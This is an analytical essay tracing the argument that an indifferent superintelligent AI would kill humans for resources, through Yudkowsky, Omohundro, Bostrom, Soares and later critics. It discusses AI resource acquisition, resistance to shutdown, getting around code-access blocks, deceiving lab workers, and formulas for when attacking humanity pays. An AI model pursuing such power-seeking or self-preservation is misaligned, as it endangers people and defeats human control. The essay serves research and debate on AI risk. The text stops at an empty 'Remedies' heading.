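# Where the argument that an indifferent AI would kill us came from: Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom and Soares

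## The sentence about atoms and the ideas before it

The indifference argument holds that a powerful enough AI that places no value on human beings would kill them, without any ill will, as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own goals. Its best-known statement comes from the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." Yudkowsky had worked out most of the argument by 2001. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later developed other parts of it.

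### Four premises

Spelled out, the line compresses four premises:

1. The AI is powerful enough to rearrange matter at will.
2. Its final goals give human survival no weight, for or against.
3. More resources would serve those goals.
4. Humans occupy, depend on or consist of resources.

"Resources" here means space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. If all four premises hold, the AI has a use for the resources people live on and the matter in their bodies, it has the means to take both, and its goals give it no reason not to. The argument is conditional, so a reader can accept every step and still doubt that anyone will build an AI that fits premises 1 and 2.

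Suppose a woman drives to work to earn money, and earns money to support her family. Supporting her family is her final goal, which she wants for its own sake. Earning money, driving and getting into the car are instrumental goals, which she has only because they help her reach it. If she loses her keys, she takes the train and gives up the goal of driving without regret. When she drives, her windscreen kills insects. She is indifferent to them, in that she isn't trying to kill or spare them and doesn't consider their deaths when she chooses a route. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues make the same point about AI in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They trace the danger to the scarce resources that humans need to survive.

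An AI that is indifferent in this sense might still keep people alive for as long as it needed them to run power stations or repair its machines. The driver likewise has no final goal concerning her engine, but she looks after it because she needs it. Premise 1 matters most here, because an AI that can rearrange matter at will can also replace whatever people do for it. It then weighs only the gain from using people's matter and living space against the difficulty of taking them, and gives no weight to human lives.

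### *Creating Friendly AI* (2001)

The reasoning is older than the sentence about atoms. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design an AI that makes plans in the real world and reliably benefits people instead of harming them. He called such a system a Friendly AI. He called final goals "supergoals" and instrumental goals "subgoals".

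He described planning as arithmetic, in which a subgoal's desirability comes from what the AI expects it to bring about. In his example, taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has a desirability of 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 percent chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. Human survival would have no desirability for an AI whose supergoals omitted it, unless it helped bring about something else the AI wanted.

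Yudkowsky used this scheme to analyse what he called the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium, a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as matter can, killing humanity in the process. Yudkowsky treated this as a variant of one of the failures people most often asked him about, and he thought a competent designer could avoid it.

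Yudkowsky thought a subgoal had "stomped" on a supergoal, and he compared the error to putting on one's shoes before one's socks. An AI with friendly supergoals might take up the problem as a favour to somebody and fail to foresee what its plan would do to that person. He expected simple precautions to catch this, such as having the AI check how many grams of matter a plan affects and think longer about plans that affect a lot. He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so is unfriendly, and that a design prone to such errors would make many minor ones in the laboratory first.

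The other way the catastrophe could happen is if programmers make the proof itself the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for reasons that would never justify six billion deaths, but the AI receives the goal without those reasons. He conceded that milder forms of the mistake were common among people who hoped to control AI systems with fixed commands.

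Premise 2 describes only the AI that has the proof as its supergoal. Extra intelligence would not make that AI safe, because it may understand that people object to its plan, but their objection doesn't count toward what it is trying to maximise. Yudkowsky's remark that a clever AI would notice the harm is a good answer for an AI that already cares about harm.

A few pages later he wrote that some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they arise under many different supergoals, whether or not a designer put them there. His main example was becoming more effective. An AI with a lasting project does better if a capable agent will be working on that project in the future, and the simplest way to arrange that is to survive and improve itself. An equally capable agent with the same goals, newly arrived from the star Aldebaran, would do just as well, so the AI's reason for surviving isn't selfish.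 He listed exceptions, such as an AI whose supergoal is to end its own existence, or one whose goal can be completed once and for all.

Yudkowsky then wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem" for Friendly AI. He reasoned that a subgoal inherits all its desirability from the supergoals it serves, so if those supergoals count human deaths as a great loss, a plan that kills people scores badly. Being common across possible minds gives a subgoal no "magical powers" in a particular one. He also thought the concept was useful, because designers could rely on some convergent subgoals, such as curiosity and self-enhancement, to appear without being built in, and could guess in advance what a failed AI would do.

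Yudkowsky did, however, list the "destructive conversion of human bodies into computronium" among the convergent subgoals to avoid. Some supergoals can be fulfilled more completely with massive computing power or massive physical capability, so an AI with such a supergoal has a reason to convert all the matter in the solar system. Although the gain from total conversion may be extremely small, he wrote that it is still enough "in the absence of any goal content that notices the current configuration", that is, if the AI attaches no value to leaving things, including people, as they are.

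That is the indifference argument with all its premises, five years before the earliest dated draft of the line about atoms. It is more careful than the line because Yudkowsky limited it to goals that more computing or physical power would fulfil further. He did not show that most goals are of this kind. The argument does not contradict his reassurance, since an AI that values people can have convergent subgoals without endangering them. He took the conversion of matter by an AI that does not value people to be the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human in virtually every domain) would be Friendly.

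### Minsky, a novel and Bostrom's two examples

Writers often credit a version of the Riemann scenario to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler later recalled a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky observed that a small goal can have an enormous subgoal. An infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the universe's resources into computers as a subgoal. Drexler's recollection dates from long after the event and concerns chess, so although the idea is the same, it doesn't establish whether Minsky also used the Riemann hypothesis.

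In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute and writing as lukeprog (2012), traced part of the idea further back, to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*. In the novel, a self-improving computer worm develops subgoals of preserving itself and acquiring resources. Much of the older material in his timeline is about rivalry between humans and machines. Samuel Butler worried in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on the planet, and the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) destroy the human race. Muehlhauser concluded that ideas about AI risk developed gradually as they passed from person to person, which fits the history of the argument about an indifferent AI.

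Soon after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, Bostrom published two short versions of the runaway problem-solver. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In 2003 he described an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paperclip example makes the argument stronger because there is no obvious number of paperclips at which the AI would stop, whereas an AI that had solved the mathematical problem might have no further use for matter.

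### The line in its chapter

Yudkowsky wrote the line about atoms for a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. The book came out in 2008, the same year as Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems, but the line was already in Yudkowsky's draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). The draft is dated 31 August 2006, and a Korean translation under that date contains the line and the whole passage that leads up to it. In the same draft, Yudkowsky said that as of January 2006 he knew of no major works on the subject to cite.

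Yudkowsky began the passage by imagining a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain, so that a subjective year passes every 31 seconds. Such a mind would find human hands and machines intolerably slow, and would look for the quickest way to get faster ones. In the route he sketched, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and gets someone, by payment or deception, to mix the contents of the vials that arrive. The resulting proteins form a primitive molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, for example as sound. The AI uses that machine to build better ones, until it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom. Yudkowsky estimated that the whole process would take about a week, and said the details were only his own speculation.

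His general term for what the AI gains is "rapid infrastructure", the means to manipulate the outside world quickly and on a large scale. With it, he argued, an unfriendly AI would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could repattern all the matter in the solar system according to its "optimization target", the region of possible futures towards which it steers. Just before the line about atoms, Yudkowsky wrote that this repatterning would be fatal unless the AI chose specifically with regard to its effect on existing patterns "such as biology and people".

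Most of this passage supports premise 1. It includes premise 2 as a condition, and premise 4 is plainly true of bodies. Its only support for premise 3 is the words "can use". Yudkowsky had shown that the AI would be able to use our atoms for something else, but he left the reader to assume that it would have a reason to. Earlier in the same chapter, he had named this inference from "could" to "will" the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Someone who commits it reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without showing that the superintelligence would have a motive to bake them.

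The chapter does contain material for a partial defence. Yudkowsky noted that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms make a working car. The same holds for living people, so an AI that rearranged all matter without regard to them would almost certainly kill them. This does not explain why the AI would want to rearrange everything. For example, the thermostat that Yudkowsky used in 2001 to introduce goals steers a room towards 73 degrees, which does not seem to require the rest of the solar system.

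Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about premise 2 since 2001. In the draft he tells a story, which he warned might not be true, about a neural network built to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network sorted new photographs perfectly in the laboratory but was useless afterwards. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He argued that an AI that learned to value human smiles could go wrong in the same way. It would please people while it was weak, but once it was strong enough it might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. If so, his earlier expectation that lesser errors would give warning in the laboratory is wrong for the most important errors, because this kind has no visible effect until the AI is powerful.

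People soon began quoting the line apart from its chapter. The journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his 2019 book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, from its opening. Soares quotes it in his 2023 post, but writes "made of atoms" instead of the original "made out of atoms".

Yudkowsky later restated it in a way that partly supplies the motive. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny, and readily agreed with one of them, that AIs are not "automatically nice". In another, the AI is a paperclip maximizer that can make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive is an "opportunity cost", the economist's term for what one gives up by not putting a thing to its best other use. This gives the AI a reason to take the atoms, but the reason depends on the example, since a paperclip maximizer always gains from more material. In his 2008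 paper, Omohundro tried to show that AI systems with quite different goals would want more resources too.

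## Omohundro's case that AI systems will seek resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources, even if their goals seemed to require few. His usual example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, it seems to need little beyond a board, an opponent and a computer. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. It followed *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, in which he had argued that self-improvement pushes AI systems towards behaving like the rational agent of economic theory.

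Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in an AI unless someone explicitly counteracts them. So a drive needn't involve any feeling, and designers who foresee it may be able to remove it. Besides the drive to acquire resources, he listed an AI's drives to understand and improve itself, make its goals explicit, behave like a rational economic agent, protect its goals and its way of measuring success, avoid being harmed, and use resources efficiently.

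### From self-improvement to expected utility

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 lecture, Omohundro counted a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Once the chess robot is capable enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware. A better search algorithm takes some effort to find and install, but it then helps in every later game, so self-improvement serves the robot's goal unusually well.

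Omohundro doubted that programmers could stop a chess robot from modifying itself. If they blocked its access to its own code, it would have a reason to get around the block, so that it could play better chess. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it could build a second program to do the improved computing.

Self-modification is also risky, because a change that subtly altered the robot's goal would spoil all its future play, as judged by its current goal. The robot therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is. Its builders may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm, or given it several goals. If they also want it to play checkers, it needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Omohundro expected such a system to write its preferences down as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

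Some preferences don't fit any utility function. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she starts in Chicago and each trip costs $200. She pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. She is $600 poorer and back where she started, with the same reason to set off again. No set of numbers can represent what she wants, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis. A chess robot with circular preferences among three designs for its own processor could waste its resources in the same way, rebuilding itself for ever.

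He generalised from this with a theorem that economists developed from John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. As Omohundro presented the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Business rivals and competing species exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a self-improving AI could search for all of its own weaknesses and remove those that took few enough resources to repair.

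Philosophers have disputed parts of this derivation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts that the threat of sure losses shows that every highly optimised agent will do so. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. Neither objection much weakens the case for the resource drive. A robot that chooses actions that lead to better chess has a reason to want a faster computer even if some of its preferences are inconsistent, provided it keeps the goal long enough to use the computer.

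### More space, time, matter and energy

Omohundro argued that AI systems will seek resources because, for almost all goals, having more space, time, matter and free energy lets a system achieve more. The chess robot can use matter to build processors, free energy to run them, space to put them in and time to search further ahead. He added that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting these things. The robot's utility function covers only chess, so its designers would have to add concern for people. He ended the lecture by urging them to include human values.

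In a later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro wrote that systems will be motivated to take resources from others by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He also expected them to find better ways to use existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy.

Omohundro's argument supplies the motive missing from Yudkowsky's line about atoms, but it leaves several questions open. Yudkowsky's 2001 version covered only some goals, and Omohundro extended the claim to "almost all" of them without surveying them. He did not show that taking resources from humans would be the easiest way to get them, and his own list of methods begins with trade. He also did not show that everyone would die, since a robot that stole computing time from data centres would fit his description and might kill nobody.

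*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project on a Utrecht University blog, objects to the chess robot example on the grounds that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which choose among legal moves, none of which acquires a computer. The objection counts against Omohundro's remark that the argument covered all the systems under discussion at his 2008 conference. But it does not apply to a machine that plans in the physical world and can predict what its actions will do there, which is the kind the indifference argument is about.

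### A universe divided into regions

Eight years later, two researchers connected with MIRI turned the argument into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe made of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are possible only with certain resources, and some produce new ones. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

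U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the agent's utility function for that region. The agent always follows a plan with the highest possible total.

Humans live in one of the regions. The agent is indifferent to that region if its score there is the same whatever happens. The region can then matter to it only as a source of resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for extracting resources from a region a "cheap lunch" if it uses up no resources, though it may need some to start. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

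Their main theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region where a cheap lunch is available. If the resources from that lunch would let the agent score higher in the other regions than it ever could without them, then every best plan extracts something from the region. The proof compares two total scores. A plan that extracts nothing from the region scores at most u elsewhere, plus a constant for the region itself. The plan that uses the cheap lunch scores more than u elsewhere, plus the same constant, so its total is higher.

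Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about what happens in the human region. If the agent rates the region's best state 5 points above its worst, and the extra resources would add 6 points elsewhere, it still extracts those resources.

Their toy model, the Bit Universe, shows how far the extraction can go. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it permanently into X and gaining one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the agent's own region is 0000 and the human region, to which it is indifferent, is 0110. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip all four of its own. In general,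 as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as one region has bits, every best plan burns all of the human region or all but one bit of it.

Giving the agent some interest in the human region doesn't preserve the arrangement people prefer. The agent sets bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0, so people who valued the pattern 0110 would still lose it.

Four assumptions do most of the work in these results:

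- The agent's score for the human region is constant, or nearly so, which is premise 2 of the indifference argument.
- Extra resources would raise its score elsewhere. This is premise 3, and the theorem takes it as a condition, so it cannot show that most goals meet it.
- Extraction pays for itself, even after any resistance from the people who live there. That depends on premise 1.
- The agent finds and follows the best plan without error, and the value of each region is independent of what happens in the others.

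Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can literally maximise and that real space has no such boundaries. Tarsney objects that the result depends on particular rules for regions and resources, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The main theorem is also weaker than the Bit Universe suggests, because it requires only that the agent take something from the region, which could include buying surplus electricity from the inhabitants.

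They use physical estimates to argue that a real agent would strip the Earth. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy. Space has far more energy, but they say an agent can collect that and the Earth's as well, so anyone who expects it to spare the Earth has to argue that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. By their figures, though, the energy in living things equals only about ten days of sunlight on the same land, so people would have more to fear from losing the land and the sunlight than from being used as fuel.

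### When attacking pays

In the Bit Universe, the human region can't fight back. Carl Shulman, whose comments had led Omohundro to make additions to his paper, considered the case where humans can. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) discussed AIs that are indifferent to humans and might be able to defeat them, but could not be confident of it. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in this case than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests, because a weaker AI is less likely to win a conflict and so has less motive to start one.

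The comparison is easy to write down. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, and let W, L and C be the utilities it assigns to winning, losing and cooperating. Attacking has the higher expected utility when

pW + (1 − p)L > C

If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperation 60, the AI gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If cooperation is worth 99, the chance has to be above 99 percent. Shulman therefore suggested that, if people cannot make AIs robustly safe, they could build ones that few resources would satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

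His argument gives no reassurance about an AI that is sure to win, since at p = 1 any difference between W and C is enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion about trade. Their agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would, and they think it is reasonable to expect this only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold for when an AI does better by confronting humans than by complying with them. The threshold depends partly on how heavily the AI discounts the future and how likely people are to shut it down.

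### Do most goals favour taking resources?

Omohundro moved quickly from the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal to the claim that AI systems will seek them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two claims in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He notes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get resources with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk.

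He then tested the claim on an agent whose desires are completely unknown. He gave each way the world could go a random value, independent of the others and with none favoured in advance, and asked what a rational agent with those desires would choose. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a single decision.

Gallow found three biases when the agent has more options or makes a series of decisions. It leans towards options that leave less to chance, though only slightly in his three-option example, where the probabilities of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent. In many simple cases it also leans towards keeping its present desires. Finally, it leans towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, if it can take a prize today or wait and choose from nine others that are equally promising, today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best,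 so the agent will probably wait. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources. A world without people might even contain fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another.

Gallow's assumption that desires are random is a severe test, however, because it makes the value of a world with a million paperclips independent of the value of a world with a million and one. The goals that people describe to machines or train into them are usually more orderly. An AI with the goal "play good chess", for example, would benefit from more computing power in a great many circumstances. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire, but he sets the point aside.

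Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a bias towards power by counting the goals that favour it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* studies agents that collect rewards as they move between states. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, while a running agent can reach several. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, the highest reward lands more often in a state that only a running agent can reach than in the shutdown state. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is the better policy for most reward functions. The researchers conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

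Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that this kind of counting predicts behaviour. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where an agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so one could make dangerous agents safe just by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent will do.

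Thorstad also thinks the usual arguments skip a question of degree. AI systems that find power useful, or sometimes seek it, would threaten humanity only if they pursued it so far that success permanently disempowered everyone. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His example gives a reason to doubt premise 2, that an AI would be indifferent, but it doesn't show that an indifferent AI would hold back, since that AI would lack those values. The question of degree still applies to an indifferent AI, because if modest resources satisfy its goal, it has little reason to take the rest.

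Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and he defends a limited form of the original claim. He treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and of probabilities it can give them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If money, energy or computing power widens that range in every direction, any expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose to have it. He concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization", because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

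When they do, it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful without knowing the goal. In one of his examples, an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent and leave the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest should rule that one out, since it is then certain of a good result. If the agent instead wants only one outcome, it should raise that outcome's chance to 25 percent, because ruling out another would raise it to only 11 percent.

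The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and a near-certain ability to bring about nearly any outcome is almost as attractive. He therefore expects arguments like Omohundro's to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of such power than that of an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things it may want. This favours the indifference argument, because its premise 1 describes an AI with a good chance of such power.

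One agent can have absolute power without taking any from another. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. An AI that wanted land for solar panels would be in this position with the people living there.

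## How Bostrom joined the two ideas and described infrastructure profusion

In 2010, Yudkowsky, Shulman and others at the Singularity Institute used Omohundro's work to explain why an AI would want the resources people depend on, a reason missing from the line about atoms. They wrote that people need scarce resources to survive, "resources for which AIs may have other uses", and cited two of Omohundro's papers.

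The 2010 paper describes a group of superintelligent AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If they had uses for that energy that served their goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive. The paper does not mention the atoms in human bodies, and its version is harder to dismiss than the line about atoms because it does not require human bodies to have any value as raw material. But the discussion takes up only two paragraphs, and the one goal they describe in any detail is reproduction, in AIs that have evolved under competition. They don't explain why a highly intelligent AI would have a goal that left people out.

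### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He pictured intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could have any amount of this skill and use it only to calculate decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

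Bostrom also answered a common first objection, that a really intelligent being would see that killing everyone is wrong. He allowed that there may be moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them might be moved to act on them, but he argued that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom's point was that the man could still plan perfectly well.

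The thesis is only about which minds are possible. It shows that premise 2 of the indifference argument could be true of a superintelligence, but leaves open whether it will be. Bostrom went a little further, writing that it would probably be technically easier to build an AI that valued only calculating the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare. This is plausible if programmers write the goal in by hand, but less so for systems that learn from human writing, because nobody writes out their goals.

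Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is more cautious than Omohundro's "almost all goals", although Bostrom wrote "almost any" in the sentence before the thesis. He also infers that agents will probably seek what would help them, an inference Gallow later questioned.

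Bostrom credited the idea to Omohundro's "two pioneering papers", but he disliked the word "drive" because he thought it suggested a psychological urge that an AI might feel and sometimes resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom was also more interested than Omohundro in when such goals fail to appear. Omohundro expected an AI to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. Bostrom noted that if an agent doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, it loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. Even intelligence can stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

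### Why the need for resources has no natural ceiling

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could easily use up more than one planet. People gather much of their wealth for comfort and status, but he called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with nobody to impress would stop at a modest level, perhaps with enough computers to run its mind and a virtual world. How useful a resource is depends on what one can make from it, and with mature technology an AI could make almost anything from matter and energy. It could use them to run itself faster and for longer, keep backup copies, or build defences.

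Meanwhile, getting more resources would become easier. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to other star systems and copy themselves using the material they find. Once one probe works, its descendants could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, and the AI would have had to build only the first. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each extra star system were worth very little to the AI. For example, an AI that cared only about what happens on its home planet could use distant matter to compute better ways of running that planet, and to protect it.

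Bostrom considered whether impatience would stop the expansion. Suppose an AI values everything half as much for each year it has to wait. A probe that it will launch in a century is worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources the launch will use. If the launch uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 units straight away, both shrink in value by the same factor and the launch is still worthwhile. But if the 3 units arrive five years later, they are worth less than 0.1 at launch, and the AI will never send the probe. Bostrom allowed elsewhere in the paper that a very high discount rate could put an AI off investing in new technology.

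Bostrom gave other exceptions. An AI that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful may do better to use what it has directly for its goal. An AI with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken all the resources within reach. If it merely suspects that other superintelligences exist, it faces strategic problems that Bostrom said nobody yet understood well. So his case for unlimited acquisition is mainly about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival or opposition, a condition close to premise 1.

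Bostrom combined the two theses at the end of the paper. An AI that wants only decimals of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. Bostrom wrote in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

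### Infrastructure profusion

Two years later, in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the resulting disaster, infrastructure profusion, as a distinct way for an AI project to fail. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on the book, summarises it as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure for some goal, "at our expense". Bostrom classed it as a malignant failure, meaning one that involves human extinction. Malignant failures require a great deal of success first, because an incompetent AI could not cause them, and they leave nobody to try again.

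Bostrom distinguished infrastructure profusion from perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves the goal it was given in a way its makers did not intend. For instance, an AI asked to make people smile might do so by acting on their facial muscles. A clever AI would know that its makers meant something else, but its goal would still be the smiles. In perverse instantiation the result itself is harmful, whereas in infrastructure profusion the result may be exactly what people wanted, such as a correct proof, and the harm comes from what the AI builds to get it. A paperclip maximizer can fail in both ways, by burying the world in paperclips or by covering it with factories.

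The reading-group post pairs Bostrom's chapter with a criticism by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that predictions of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and asks why intelligent robots would want to take over the world. His premise is nearly the orthogonality thesis. The premise counts against stories in which an AI takes over because it is intelligent or likes to dominate, but not against infrastructure profusion, because an AI with no desire to dominate could still want land for its factories.

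### An AI that wants only ten paperclips

Bostrom argued that even a modest goal, the obvious safeguard against this outcome, might not make an AI stop. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2001 that an AI would have nothing further to do once it achieved a goal that could not then be undone. Bostrom's example was making 32 paperclips in the 2012 paper and a million in the book, but the exact number makes little difference to his argument.

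Suppose an AI wants exactly ten paperclips and nothing else. It assigns a utility of 1 to any outcome with ten paperclips and 0 to every other outcome. It makes ten, inspects them, and is 99.99 percent sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility if it stops now is 0.9999. Suppose also that a recount, by letting it correct a mistake, would be expected to raise that to 0.99995. The gain is tiny, but the AI gives up nothing it values to get it, so it counts again. Because it can never be completely certain, further checking always offers some gain, and it goes on to build better instruments and more computers to work out how it might have been deceived.

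This adds a condition to Yudkowsky's remark. Even if the paperclips are finished for good, the AI has to be certain that they are. A real machine might reach certainty by rounding. If each check halved the remaining doubt, a program that stored its confidence as an ordinary 64-bit number would round it up to 1 after about forty checks. The example depends on a perfect maximiser that never ignores even the smallest difference.

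It also depends on the AI being able to take resources safely. If the AI almost certainly has ten paperclips already, attacking humanity can raise its expected utility by at most 0.0001. If people would destroy the paperclips after defeating it, Shulman's comparison implies that the AI should attack only if it is more than 99.99 percent sure of winning. If they would switch it off but leave the paperclips intact, it would lose almost nothing by failing. A modest goal therefore makes an AI more cautious in some conflicts, but does not protect people from an AI that is certain to win.

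### Remedies

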